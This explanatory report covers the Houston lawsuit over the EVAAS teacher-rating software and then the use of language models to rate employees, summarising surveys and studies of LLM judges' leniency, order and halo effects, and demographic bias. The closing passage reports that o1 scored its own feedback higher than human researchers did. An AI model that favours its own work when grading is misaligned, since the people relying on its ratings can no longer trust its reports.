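Researchers who have the scores can study their reliability and validity without seeing the code. *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)* used the results of more than 1,700 Houston teachers to examine SAS's claim that its estimates were precise, reliable and unbiased. Outside scholars had never had access to such results before. This kind of study can reveal a pattern of bias, but not whether a clerical error caused a particular teacher's score.

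### Overturning the policy and keeping the secret

The district warned that the Due Process Clause did not entitle the teachers to "put SAS out of business" by forcing it to reveal its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but added that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. He reasoned that if a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on secret algorithms in a way that denies employees minimum due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

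This approach spares the judge from deciding which parts of the software deserve protection. The company can keep all of it secret, but doing so may lose it customers who need to justify their decisions in court. Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, point out that SAS's secrecy left the Houston district unable to defend itself, because the district couldn't supply the information the teachers wanted.

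The district also argued that the Constitution did not require replicating a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith answered that SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places, and that a difference of one-hundredth could change a teacher's rating. That is a good reason for exact checks of scores close to a cut point. For a teacher far below it, an approximate check would usually show that the rating was right, and the opinion does not explain why due process would require more.

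### A preliminary ruling

The district asked for summary judgment, which lets one side win without a trial if the other side's evidence could not support a verdict. A judge deciding such a request must interpret the evidence in favour of the side opposing it. Smith denied the request on the claim about checking scores and granted it on all the others. He did not order the district to stop using EVAAS.

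Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020) go further in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, writing that the court found a violation of the teachers' rights, although they also describe the result as a viable claim. Amrein-Beardsley had been an expert witness for the teachers. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, stress that the district could still have won at trial with further evidence, such as proof that SAS had tested its software thoroughly. But winning would have been difficult after the district conceded that nobody could independently verify a score.

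The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though other judges can follow its reasoning if they find it persuasive. It carries the same weight as a decision by any other federal trial judge, because both sides had agreed to let a magistrate judge decide the whole case. *Banks* does bind federal trial courts in the Fifth Circuit, but a judge there could disagree with Smith about whether it covers value-added scores.

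### What the settlement changed

The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, before the ruling. This did not end the case, because it was still considering other value-added models and had not ruled out a return to EVAAS. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, an announcement by the national teachers' union, the district agreed to the following terms:

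- It would not use value-added scores to terminate a teacher who could not independently test or challenge the score.
- It would set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to recommend changes to teacher appraisal.
- It would pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

Loewus also reported the payment and the district's promise not to dismiss teachers over "unverifiable" scores. The district could still use value-added scores for other purposes, or for dismissals if teachers could check them. Capo said the promise ended dismissals based on value-added scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

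The announced settlement terms did little for teachers who had already left. AFT reported that after the May ruling, Capo called on the district to clear the record of every teacher with a negative evaluation. The settlement announcement mentioned neither clearing records nor reinstating teachers.

The settlement applied only to Houston. In a separate case, four teachers' associations had sued Texas over its recommended appraisal system. Mitchell (2017) reported in *ATPE settles lawsuit over state's teacher evaluation system* that the state agreed to remove a rule requiring districts to choose from four measures of student growth, including value-added data. Districts could still use value-added scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*.

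Under a newer evaluation plan, the Houston Independent School District still bases part of a teacher's rating on student test scores, mainly those of the teacher's own students. The plan does not adjust for class size or the number of students learning English. A simpler measure may be easier for teachers to check, but it can leave out more of what affects their students' results.

### Little influence on later courts

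Scholars have paid more attention to the ruling than judges have. One legal database lists only three later cases that cite *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, and no court appears to have adopted or rejected its reasoning in a prominent decision. Because the parties settled, the Fifth Circuit never reviewed Smith's interpretation of *Banks*. By then, states were also starting to drop test-based evaluation, so fewer teachers had reason to bring similar cases.

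The ruling has nevertheless become a standard example in discussions of automated decisions. It appears in a casebook on law and algorithms published on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, and the AI Incident Database lists Houston's use of EVAAS as Incident 96.

### How much a public employer should disclose

Some courts have required less disclosure than Smith seemed to expect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to a criminal sentence that was based partly on a proprietary risk score. The company that made the score had published its variables but not their weights. Coglianese and Lampmann find this especially notable because the defendant's liberty was at stake. Smith cited *Loomis* in a footnote, noting that the risk score had not determined the sentence. In Houston, by contrast, a low score was an official ground for ending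 a teacher's contract.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that a government can usually satisfy procedural due process without publishing its source code. They say the government should state the algorithm's goal, give people the data it holds about them, report how often the algorithm is wrong, and disclose the results of tests showing that the program ran properly.

Giving Houston teachers their students' full test histories would have helped them find errors in their own data. The district would have had more difficulty giving them an error rate. Coglianese and Lehr use the example of predicting whether someone is disabled, where an agency can compare its predictions with known cases. A school district has no known cases to compare with its labels for teachers, so it can only estimate how often those labels are wrong.

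Tests of the program come closest to answering Smith's concern. Coglianese and Lehr mention cryptographic methods that let an agency commit to a program in advance and later prove that it used the same program for everyone, while keeping the program secret. But these methods might not catch a mistake like the one in Washington. If the typo was already in the program when the agency committed to it, the proof would only confirm that everyone's score came from the same faulty code. Someone would still have to compare the code with the method it was supposed to carry out.

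A district can best secure this information before it signs the contract. Coglianese and Lampmann recommend terms that require the supplier to disclose the algorithm's goal, evidence that it works and each person's own data. The supplier would also agree in advance to let a judge privately inspect any true trade secrets. SAS's published guide to the Tennessee version of EVAAS suggests that a company can describe its method in considerable detail without revealing its software.

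Public-records law is a weaker substitute. *Access to Algorithms* argues that it offers underused legal support for transparency, but a records request may fail if the agency never obtained the information, as in Houston. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. They almost never received enough information to understand and evaluate the programs, partly because of excessive trade-secrecy claims. But governments did not always accept the secrecy terms suppliers wanted, and suppliers often claimed secrecy for less material when they had to mark each secret passage themselves.

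Private employers can negotiate for the same terms. Coglianese and Lampmann note that many of the same issues arise when companies buy AI services. However, a company's employees can't use the Due Process Clause to insist on those terms.

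## How language models are used to rate workers

Private companies use language models in employee reviews mainly to save managers time. Some managers use a model only to tidy their own sentences, while other employers have a model score every conversation between an employee and a customer. The steps are much the same, but the share of the judgement left to the manager differs greatly.

### From records to a rating

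The employer, or the software it has bought, first selects records of the work. For office staff, these may be self-reviews, colleagues' comments and progress towards agreed goals. The payroll company Rippling sells a rating tool that uses programmers' source code, salespeople's call transcripts, and support agents' emails and chats, according to the company's *Meet Talent Signal* (2024). Josh Bersin's *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* (2024), an industry analyst's account of the tool, also lists activity counts such as closed sales and lines of code.

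A support agent may handle thousands of conversations a year, so the software often has to reduce how much the model reads. It can sample the conversations, or have the model summarise each one and then summarise the summaries. A detail left out of an early summary can't affect the final rating.

The software then sends the model a prompt containing the records, the instructions and often a rubric, which describes what earns a high or low score. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces a prompt for rating call-centre agents. It instructs the model to list an agent's strengths in a conversation and then give a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Zero means no clear strengths, 100 means consistently strong technique, and scores in between are "proportional". These guidelines don't define the difference between a 70 and an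 80, so an employer that set a cut point at 75 would be relying on an undefined distinction.

A manager usually receives the output, edits or accepts it, and decides on a rating. At some companies, managers then meet to compare employees and adjust the ratings, a step called calibration. SHRM, an association of human resources (HR) professionals, reported that the consulting firm Accenture planned to provide these meetings with AI summaries of each person's feedback, recognition and performance against objectives. In its guide to AI uses, SHRM warns that such a summary can "anchor the room before discussion starts".

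### One employee file, three drafts

Suppose an employer wants a language model to draft a performance review of a customer support agent. The agent closed 900 customer requests, or tickets, last year, while the average colleague closed 1,200. Customers rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the colleagues 4.3. But 60 percent of the agent's tickets were refund disputes, compared with 20 percent for colleagues, because supervisors give this agent the hardest cases. A dispute takes about half an hour, and any other ticket takes about ten minutes. In December, the agent struggled with new software and handed over two cases late.

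| Records given to the model | What they show | Likely conclusion of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the year | 900 tickets against 1,200; satisfaction of 3.9 against 4.3 | Slow, and less popular with customers than colleagues are |
| Totals for each type of ticket | Disputes: 3.5 against 3.3. Other tickets: 4.6 against 4.5. Handling time: 330 hours against 280 | Takes the hardest cases and does better than colleagues on both types |
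| December's tickets and one colleague's comment | Two late handovers | Needs to become more reliable |

The agent gets higher ratings than the colleagues on both types of ticket but has a lower overall average, because customers give disputes lower ratings whoever handles them, and disputes make up 60% of the agent's tickets but only 20% of the colleagues'. The agent's average is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 3.94, and the colleagues' is 0.2 × 3.3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.26.

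All three drafts could accurately summarize the records they were based on. A manager who checked the first draft against the yearly totals would find no mistake. Mark Taylor, the Knox County teacher, had a similar problem because the rating covered only a small fraction of Taylor's students. But Taylor at least knew which students had counted, while the support agent may see only the finished review, not which records it was based on.

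Often nobody chooses the records carefully, and the software uses whatever is easiest to collect. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, points out that attempts at objective evaluation have long favoured what is easy to measure and missed contributions such as mentoring. Dellarocas thinks language models could help by finding the memo or project report in which someone corrected a bad plan. Employees would choose which episodes to include, managers would read the original documents, and the model would never produce a rating. Private messages would be excluded.

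### Help with the manager's wording

A language model has the least influence when a manager has already judged the employee and wants help only with the prose. JPMorgan Chase tries to keep its managers close to this use. The bank lets them write reviews with an internal chatbot but forbids them to use AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotions, according to Carrier Management (2025). But the chatbot can also generate review text from a manager's prompts, rather than only polish what the manager has written.

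According to International Accounting Bulletin, Boston Consulting Group has said that using AI cuts the time its staff spend writing reviews by up to 40 percent. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether the reviews became fairer or more accurate.

Even polishing a review can affect how people read it. Dellarocas argues that polishing makes every review sound equally convincing, so weak evidence is harder to notice. A promotion committee could once take a vague, clumsy paragraph as a clue that the manager had seen little of the employee's work, but it loses that clue when the paragraph has been polished.

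### Drafts based on company records

Citi launched Citi Performance Assist in October 2025. The tool gathers information about an employee from the bank's internal systems and drafts the manager's review. The bank's head of total rewards told HR Dive that managers remain fully responsible for checking and finalising the text. Employees can opt out, and fewer than 1 percent have done so. Citi takes this as a sign that staff are comfortable with the tool, but some may not opt out because they don't want their manager to know they object.

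Citi employees with access to the bank's AI tools can also use them to draft their self-evaluations. If Performance Assist draws on these self-evaluations, it will summarise text that a model helped to write. The manager may then find it hard to distinguish what the employee achieved from how well the software described it.

The argument for drafting reviews from records is that managers see little of an employee's work on their own. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, told Carrier Management that a manager with a few hours might read 2 percent of an employee's work and base the whole review on it. He uses AI to summarise peer feedback and the year's work but says the opinions in the review are his own.

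David Walton, a lawyer at the firm Fisher Phillips, advises employers to start with text a person has written rather than have a model generate a complete review from unsorted notes. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), which quotes this advice, adds that it is unclear how far companies rely on the software for judgement as well as writing. The two are hard to separate in practice, because opening a draft with two late handovers implies that they matter, even if the draft contains no score.

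### Scores for calls, tickets and code

*Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes how call centres used recorded data to rate, rank and discipline workers before they had language models. Supervisors could check only a small share of the conversations because listening takes so long, whereas a language model can score all of them.

In *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?*, Sweeney (2026) describes how Tailor Brands, which helps people start and run businesses, uses AI to analyse every customer-support ticket every day and score how the employee handled it. Managers used to read some of the tickets. Now they typically read an employee's highest- and lowest-scoring ones before giving feedback.

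Scoring all of a worker's output removes the chance error that comes from sampling. Suppose an agent handles 50 tickets in a week and their quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a manager reads five at random, the average has a standard error of about 4 points. Scoring all 50 removes that error. But if the model wrongly takes 6 points off short replies, an agent who writes briefly and well will score 6 points too low no matter how many tickets the model scores. More data could not remove this kind of bias from the teacher ratings either.

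Rippling's Talent Signal gives each new employee one of three labels after 90 days: "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". Managers can give the label a thumbs up or down. For the highest and lowest labels, Rippling says the tool also produces a report that links to examples of the person's work. Bersin's account suggests that the tool looks for patterns in the language and code of high performers and applies them to everyone else. If so, it could mark down a good salesperson for having an unusual style. Rippling calls the results "promising", but its announcement doesn't include an error rate.

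Most other evidence about scoring tools also comes from the companies that sell them. Webex (2026) promises "consistent and unbiased" scores for every customer conversation, while noting that human evaluators can adjust the scores. Level AI claims over 90 percent agreement with expert human scorers. That figure means little unless we know how often the experts gave each answer. If they answered "yes" to "Was the agent polite?" for 90 percent of calls, a program that always answered "yes" would agree with them 90 percent of the time.

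### Promotion, pay and dismissal

Employers rarely say publicly that they let a language model choose whom to promote or dismiss. The evidence that some employers do this comes mainly from surveys, many sponsored by companies that sell HR software or help people write résumés. JPMorgan forbids using AI for promotion decisions.

*3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a survey that ResumeTemplates.com commissioned in July 2026. It covered 1,000 US managers who worked at companies with more than 500 employees and already used AI in decisions about their staff. Of these managers, 59 percent used AI to help decide layoffs and 58 percent to help decide firings, and 43 percent said they had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. Because the survey excluded managers who didn't use AI in such decisions, it doesn't show how common these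 practices are among managers in general.

The most widely quoted survey is Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, from 2025. Of the 65 percent of managers who used AI at work, 91 percent used it to assess performance and 77 percent to decide promotions. That is about 59 and 50 percent of all the managers surveyed. Sweeney's article quotes the 91 percent as if it applied to all the managers surveyed.

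HiBob, which sells HR software, published figures in November 2026 suggesting that AI now informs about 64 percent of performance ratings, 51 percent of promotions and 42 percent of redundancies. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) does not make clear whether these are shares of decisions or of HR professionals. HiBob also found that 57 percent of the HR professionals who used AI to review such decisions had reconsidered someone they first passed over for promotion. Those people were not necessarily promoted, and HiBob has an interest in showing that AI helps employees.

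SHRM's figures are much lower. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM's report on a December 2025 survey, found that 39 percent of HR professionals worked in organisations that used AI in HR, most often for recruiting. The report gives the number of respondents as both 1,908 and 1,722. According to SHRM's guide, 9 percent use AI to help managers give feedback, 4 percent to prepare calibration meetings, and 3 percent to identify people ready for promotion.

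These numbers are probably more accurate for tools that HR departments run, because SHRM did not limit its survey to AI users. But HR departments may not know how managers use chatbots on their own. In a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33 percent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. In a similar survey a year earlier, the figure was 41 percent. Together, the surveys suggest that a substantial minority of managers use AI to help write reviews, but nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many let AI decide the outcome.

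### Public universities

Some public employers encourage managers to use these tools too. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte's *How Managers Can Use AI to Support Employee Appraisals* (2026) recommends Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot for organising notes and drafting appraisals. The University of Michigan suggests using AI as a copy editor, or to turn notes, goals and project outcomes into a draft, and its *Performance Evaluations* makes supervisors fully responsible for the content.

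One suggested prompt in UNC Charlotte's *Appraisal/Evaluation Prompts* (2026) reverses the usual order of an evaluation by starting with the rating. The manager asks the model for text that "corresponds to the appropriate performance rating" on a three-point scale, using only general descriptions of behaviour. The university's wording for the lowest rating includes missed deadlines, so a manager who had already chosen that rating could get a paragraph about missed deadlines without having mentioned any to the model.

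The risk is greater because UNC Charlotte's *General Tips for Managers Using AI Effectively* (2026) tells managers to leave out names and confidential incidents. This protects employees' privacy but removes some of the facts that would make the text specific to one person. The university does tell managers to supply accuracy, context and judgement themselves.

Universities may also use language models to judge research. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with experts in internal departmental reviews, which can inform promotion decisions. ChatGPT's reports were more general and repetitive than the experts' and showed less knowledge of the field. The study tested a possible use and does not show that any university promotes staff this way. There also appears to be no well-documented case so far of a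 US school district using a language model to set teachers' formal ratings.

### How this differs from a value-added model

| | Value-added model | Language-model rating |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Students' test scores | Text and numbers from records of the work |
| Method | An equation written for the purpose | Instructions in ordinary language, given to a general-purpose model |
| Same records, run again | Same score | Possibly a different score |
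| Correcting one person's records | Can change other people's scores | Usually affects only that person |
| Standard error | Usually calculated with the score | Usually not published |

A language model generates text in small pieces, calculating a probability for every possible next piece each time. Suppose that, for one call, it gives a 10 percent probability to a score of 2, 50 percent to a 3 and 40 percent to a 4. Software that always takes the most likely score will record a 3 every time, while software that picks at random according to these probabilities will record a 3 only half the time from the same transcript. If an agent's 100 calls are all this uncertain, the randomness almost cancels out and typically moves the agent's average by only 0.06 points. When the model drafts a yearly review once from the whole file, there is no averaging to reduce the randomness.

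The prompt also partly determines how a worker is rated, as the equation does in a value-added model. Western Growers, a farm trade association, warns that a vague request such as "write an evaluation for Alex" can produce stereotypes or exaggerated praise. A language model may also not adjust for difficult customers unless the prompt asks it to and the records show which customers were difficult.

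Ratings also depend on which model is used. *You Are Rejected!* (2025), a study of hiring evaluations, gave nine models the same completed questionnaire and had them act as HR managers. Seven recommended the reference candidate with reservations. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, strongly recommended that candidate and every other. These are older models and the task was hiring, but the result shows how ratings could change when a supplier switches models, even if the work and the prompt stayed the same.

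A language-model rating should be easier to correct in one respect than a Houston teacher's score was. An employer can usually remove a wrongly attributed ticket and rerun one worker's rating without changing anyone else's, unless the software ranks workers against each other. The employer can repeat the original rating only if it kept the records, the prompt, the settings and the exact model version.

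The standard error is missing partly by choice, since an employer that scores every ticket has enough data to estimate one. If an agent's scores on 50 tickets are independent and have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of their average is 15/√50, or about 2 points. Like Houston's standard errors, this would not account for anything that affected all the tickets at once, such as a badly worded prompt or a month of unusually angry customers.

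## How accurate and stable language-model ratings are

Like researchers who studied teacher ratings, those who study language-model ratings seldom know what the right rating was. Some have used tasks with a known result, while others have compared the models' ratings with experts' or checked whether a model gives the same work the same rating twice. Most of these studies used essays, job applications or chatbot answers rather than employees' work.

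### Chief executives and job applicants

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, three rating tasks, each with more objective information than the last. The first was to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executive of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The prompt contained only the person's name, the company and a five-point scale, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. It rated about 60 percent of the executives "meets expectations", the middle rating, and almost none below that.

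That could have been fair, since the people who run very large companies may all be competent. The researchers therefore changed the scale so that each rating stood for a fifth of the group, with 1 for the worst 20 percent. About 100 executives should then have received a 1, but the model gave it to only one, or 0.2 percent of the group. When it rated five executives in the same prompt, the share rose only to 0.8 percent.

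Human managers are similarly lenient, as the old teacher evaluations showed. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned leniency from human writing, in which harsh judgements of people are rare. If so, replacing managers' ratings with a model's could leave an employer with ratings that vary just as little from worker to worker.

For the second task, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality. A separate run of the model then rated them without being told the intended level. When it rated the applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, it gave most of the worst ones a 2 or 3 instead of a 1, and its ratings were off by about 0.75 of a level on average. Rating five together reduced the average error to about 0.5. Because the same model wrote and rated the applications, they may have been easier for it to tell apart than applications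 written by people.

The scale based on fifths greatly improved the distribution of ratings, and with five applications per prompt, the model put about 20 percent in each category, as instructed. Accuracy also improved, but this was because the model could compare applications side by side, and the change of scale had almost no effect. Like New York's fixed percentages for teachers, such a scale can produce the intended number of low ratings but assign them to the wrong people.

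### The best possible use of one page

The third task had a correct answer. In an earlier experiment, workers hired online had typed out distorted text from 100 images, spread over ten pages. A worker's true performance was the percentage of images typed correctly. The rater was given the worker's result for one page, chosen at random, along with the average for 780 workers (42.5 percent) and the standard deviation (15.5). It was not given the page's time limit, which was 25 seconds for some pages and as little as 17 for others.

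Human raters had received the same information. Those who also knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus rated the same result about 10 points higher, a difference worth about 20 cents to the worker. Telling GPT-5-mini about the bonus did not change its ratings. Its ratings were closer to the workers' true performance than the human ratings were, by about 9 points without the bonus and 13 points with it.

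The model's ratings almost exactly followed this rule:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × observed score

Suppose worker A got seven of the ten images right on the selected page and worker B got three.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 70 | 30 |
| 0.525 × observed score | 36.75 | 15.75 |
| Rating | 56.95 | 35.95 |
| Observed score minus the average of 42.5 | +27.5 | −12.5 |
| Rating minus the average of 42.5 | +14.45 | −6.55 |

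Each rating is a little over half as far from the average as the observed score. This is shrinkage, the adjustment that value-added models make for chance, with *r* equal to 0.525. The rule can also take this form:

rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (observed score − 42.5)

The prompt contained no such formula, but the model's ratings were close to the best possible estimates from a single page. They could still be badly wrong for individuals, because one page contains little information about the other nine. The typical remaining error is 15.5 × √(1 − 0.525), or about 10.7 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, worker B has about a 27 percent chance of being better than average and an 8 percent chance of being better than worker A. The two could have done equally well overall if A's page was a slow one and B's a fast one.

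Using five random pages instead of one would reduce the typical error to about 4.7 points. A better model could do little to reduce it.

The human raters' main weakness was that individual raters gave very different ratings for the same result. On average, they responded to the page score much as the model did, adding 0.573 points to their rating for each extra point. Averaging the ratings of several people would remove much of this inconsistency, but not the generosity that came with the bonus.

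GPT-5-mini had a random sample of the work, an objective count of successes, and the average and spread for everyone else. Few employers can give a model this much information. It still gave 56.5 percent of the workers the middle rating on the ordinary five-point scale, but it had no guidance on how good a worker must be to "exceed expectations".

### Written work and the halo effect

*From Text to Insight* (2026), a study in *Personnel Psychology*, is closer to office work. It compares ratings of 744 pieces of "knowledge-based" work with the consensus of outside experts. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of other people. The models were also more consistent than the human raters.

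The correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 are easier to compare as the probability that a rater agrees with the experts about which of two pieces of work is better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that probability is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the rater's correlation with the experts. It is about 71 percent for the best model and 67 percent for the pooled human ratings. Even the best model would therefore put about three in ten pairs in the opposite order to the experts. An appraisal also covers a person's whole year, including work that leaves no document.

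The study also tested for the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. For example, a programmer who writes charming emails might get a higher score for code. An earlier version of the paper, *From Text to Insight* (2024), tested only GPT-4 and found it prone to the effect. The 2026 version reports a decline of 35.6 percent for GPT-4 but minimal effects for newer models.

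Other studies suggest that the problem remains in some settings. *Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found significant halo effects when models rated invented job applications that included irrelevant information, especially images from social media. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a language model's ratings of business models shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when an added sentence named a famous investor or entrepreneur as a backer. If ratings of employees respond in the same way, a note of praise from a senior executive could raise an employee's scores for unrelated work. An employer could check this by adding such a note to some files and rating them again.

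### Consistent verdicts and misleading percentages

Value-added scores often swung from year to year, but a language model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of answers written by AI systems, not of employees. Typically, a model compared two answers and picked the better one. The researchers set each model to give its most likely output.

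On a set of comparisons called MT-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 19 percent of its verdicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and swapping changed 12 percent of its verdicts. High repeatability doesn't make a judge useful, because one that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable.

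Some other models were much more consistent. Swapping the order changed fewer than 4 percent of the verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the risk matters for employers, because comparing people side by side made GPT-5-mini's ratings of applicants more accurate. If the software always lists employees alphabetically, the same people will come first every year, so the employer would have to run each comparison in several orders.

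The study also compared two ways of measuring agreement with people. The first is the percentage of verdicts that match, which was about 85 percent for the best models on MT-Bench. The second, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that always answers "yes" has a kappa of 0, even if experts say "yes" for most calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85 percent of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51, the highest on that benchmark.

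Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but the two figures seem to cover different sets of comparisons. The 85 percent excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is about one-third, as the researchers assume, 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 implies that the model matched only about 67 percent of the verdicts with ties included. Ties, which the model handled badly, therefore probably account for much of the gap.

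An employer that is told of "85 percent agreement" should ask how much of that agreement would occur by chance and which cases the supplier left out. Leaving out cases in which experts saw no clear difference makes a model look better, but such cases are common near the cutoff between two ratings, where a small error can change someone's rating.

Accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96 percent of the correct verdicts there, with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so some may do better in normal use. The older concern that models favor longer answers has faded. None of the 21 showed more than a tiny preference for them on MT-Bench, although the researchers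 tried only one set of instructions.

### Strict models and lenient models

A model can put work in roughly the right order and still rate all of it too harshly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest model's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient model's, yet all the models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure harshness, because it stays the same if a rater takes 200 points off every essay.

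People also differ in strictness, but training makes them much more alike. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained human markers' average marks differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the models' averages differed by 15 to 33 percent.

Strictness matters most when there is a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays passed under the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict model. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to correct the model's average. Wrongly failed essays fell to 10 percent of the total, but wrongly passed ones rose from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Some of these disagreements may be due to mistakes in the human marks, which came from practice websites and not from official examiners.

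Updating a model can change how strictly it grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose scores average 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and an employer flags everyone who scores below 60. About 16 percent of the staff are flagged. If the supplier switches to a version that is 13 points stricter, about 62 percent are flagged, even though nobody's work has changed. Houston's index compared teachers with the district average, so it would not have had this problem.

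The direction of the error depends on the task. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four models and three experts with psychiatric training rated replies to people seeking mental-health support. The models gave systematically higher ratings than the experts. The models' ratings were reliable for a reply's guidance and information but less precise for its empathy, so a call centre that uses a model to score its agents' empathy may be relying on one of the model's less precise ratings.

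### Judging lessons from a transcript

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested 16 language models against both older ways of rating teachers. They gave the models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from a study of four US school districts. Trained observers had already rated videos of the same lessons, and the teachers had value-added scores.

The models' ratings were more similar to one another than to the observers' ratings. They also often correlated negatively with value-added scores, so the models tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students learned less. Value-added scores contain a lot of chance error, but such error normally pulls a correlation towards zero and reverses it only by luck in a small sample. Combining several models made the mismatch with student learning worse.

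Hardy and Kim suspect that the models learned the same general idea of good teaching from their training text, which includes few transcripts of real elementary lessons. If so, changing the model or the prompt would not help much. These choices reliably accounted for only 15 percent of the error. But the comparison slightly favors the observers, because they could watch the class.

In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5's ratings of 87 recordings from Hong Kong kindergartens with those of human raters. They expected the closest agreement on how teachers use language to instruct children. Agreement was relatively high on the quality of teachers' feedback and on emotional support. It was lower on other parts of instruction and on how well the teacher organised the class, which is hard to judge without seeing whether the children are paying attention.

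The researchers had also chosen recordings with clear sound and preferred classes with only one teacher, which excluded 83 percent of the available videos. A model would probably do worse on recordings from ordinary classrooms. The researchers recommend using model scores for preliminary screening and to help teachers reflect on their work, not for high-stakes evaluation.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models (LLMs) to Measure Aspiring School Leaders’ Capacities*, six models scored the written answers that 189 aspiring principals in Tennessee gave to a scenario about hiring a teacher. The models produced valid responses for 96 percent of the item scores, but a valid response can still contain a wrong score.

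### The same work under another name

To test a model for demographic bias, researchers often change only the name or the stated group on a document and run the model again. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron rated the same résumé for an orthopaedic surgeon under different names. The median score was 78 under names associated with Hispanic men and 85 under names associated with South Asian women.

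An employer can't assume which group a model's bias will favour. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study of about 361,000 evaluations in which female candidates received higher scores. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a hiring audit with modest differences in favour of women and non-White candidates, but also a study in which GPT models recommended rejecting Black mortgage applicants more often than otherwise identical applicants. The favoured group can even vary between occupations. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o scored résumés with male names slightly lower in human resources and slightly higher in business development.

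Simple instructions do not reliably correct bias. *Prestige over merit* cites evidence that telling a model to be fair often reduces bias only superficially. Asking for reasons may not help either. In *Veracity Bias and Beyond* (2025), models on average gave the same essay a higher score when the stated author was Hispanic than when the author was Asian, and requiring a written rationale made almost no difference. This result does not show whether the rationales describe what produced the scores.

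An employer can remove names before the model reads the records. This is easier for a résumé than for a year of emails and chats, where colleagues may mention a pregnancy, a religious holiday or an accent. These experiments mostly used job applications and essays, so they don't show how large the bias would be in an appraisal, where the model has much more evidence about the person's work.

### When workers write for the model

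Some employees now use AI to draft self-reviews that another AI system may read. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this could affect ratings. OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on students' answers in a programming course, and three researchers and o1 then scored all of it. Both the researchers and o1 rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', but o1 gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did.

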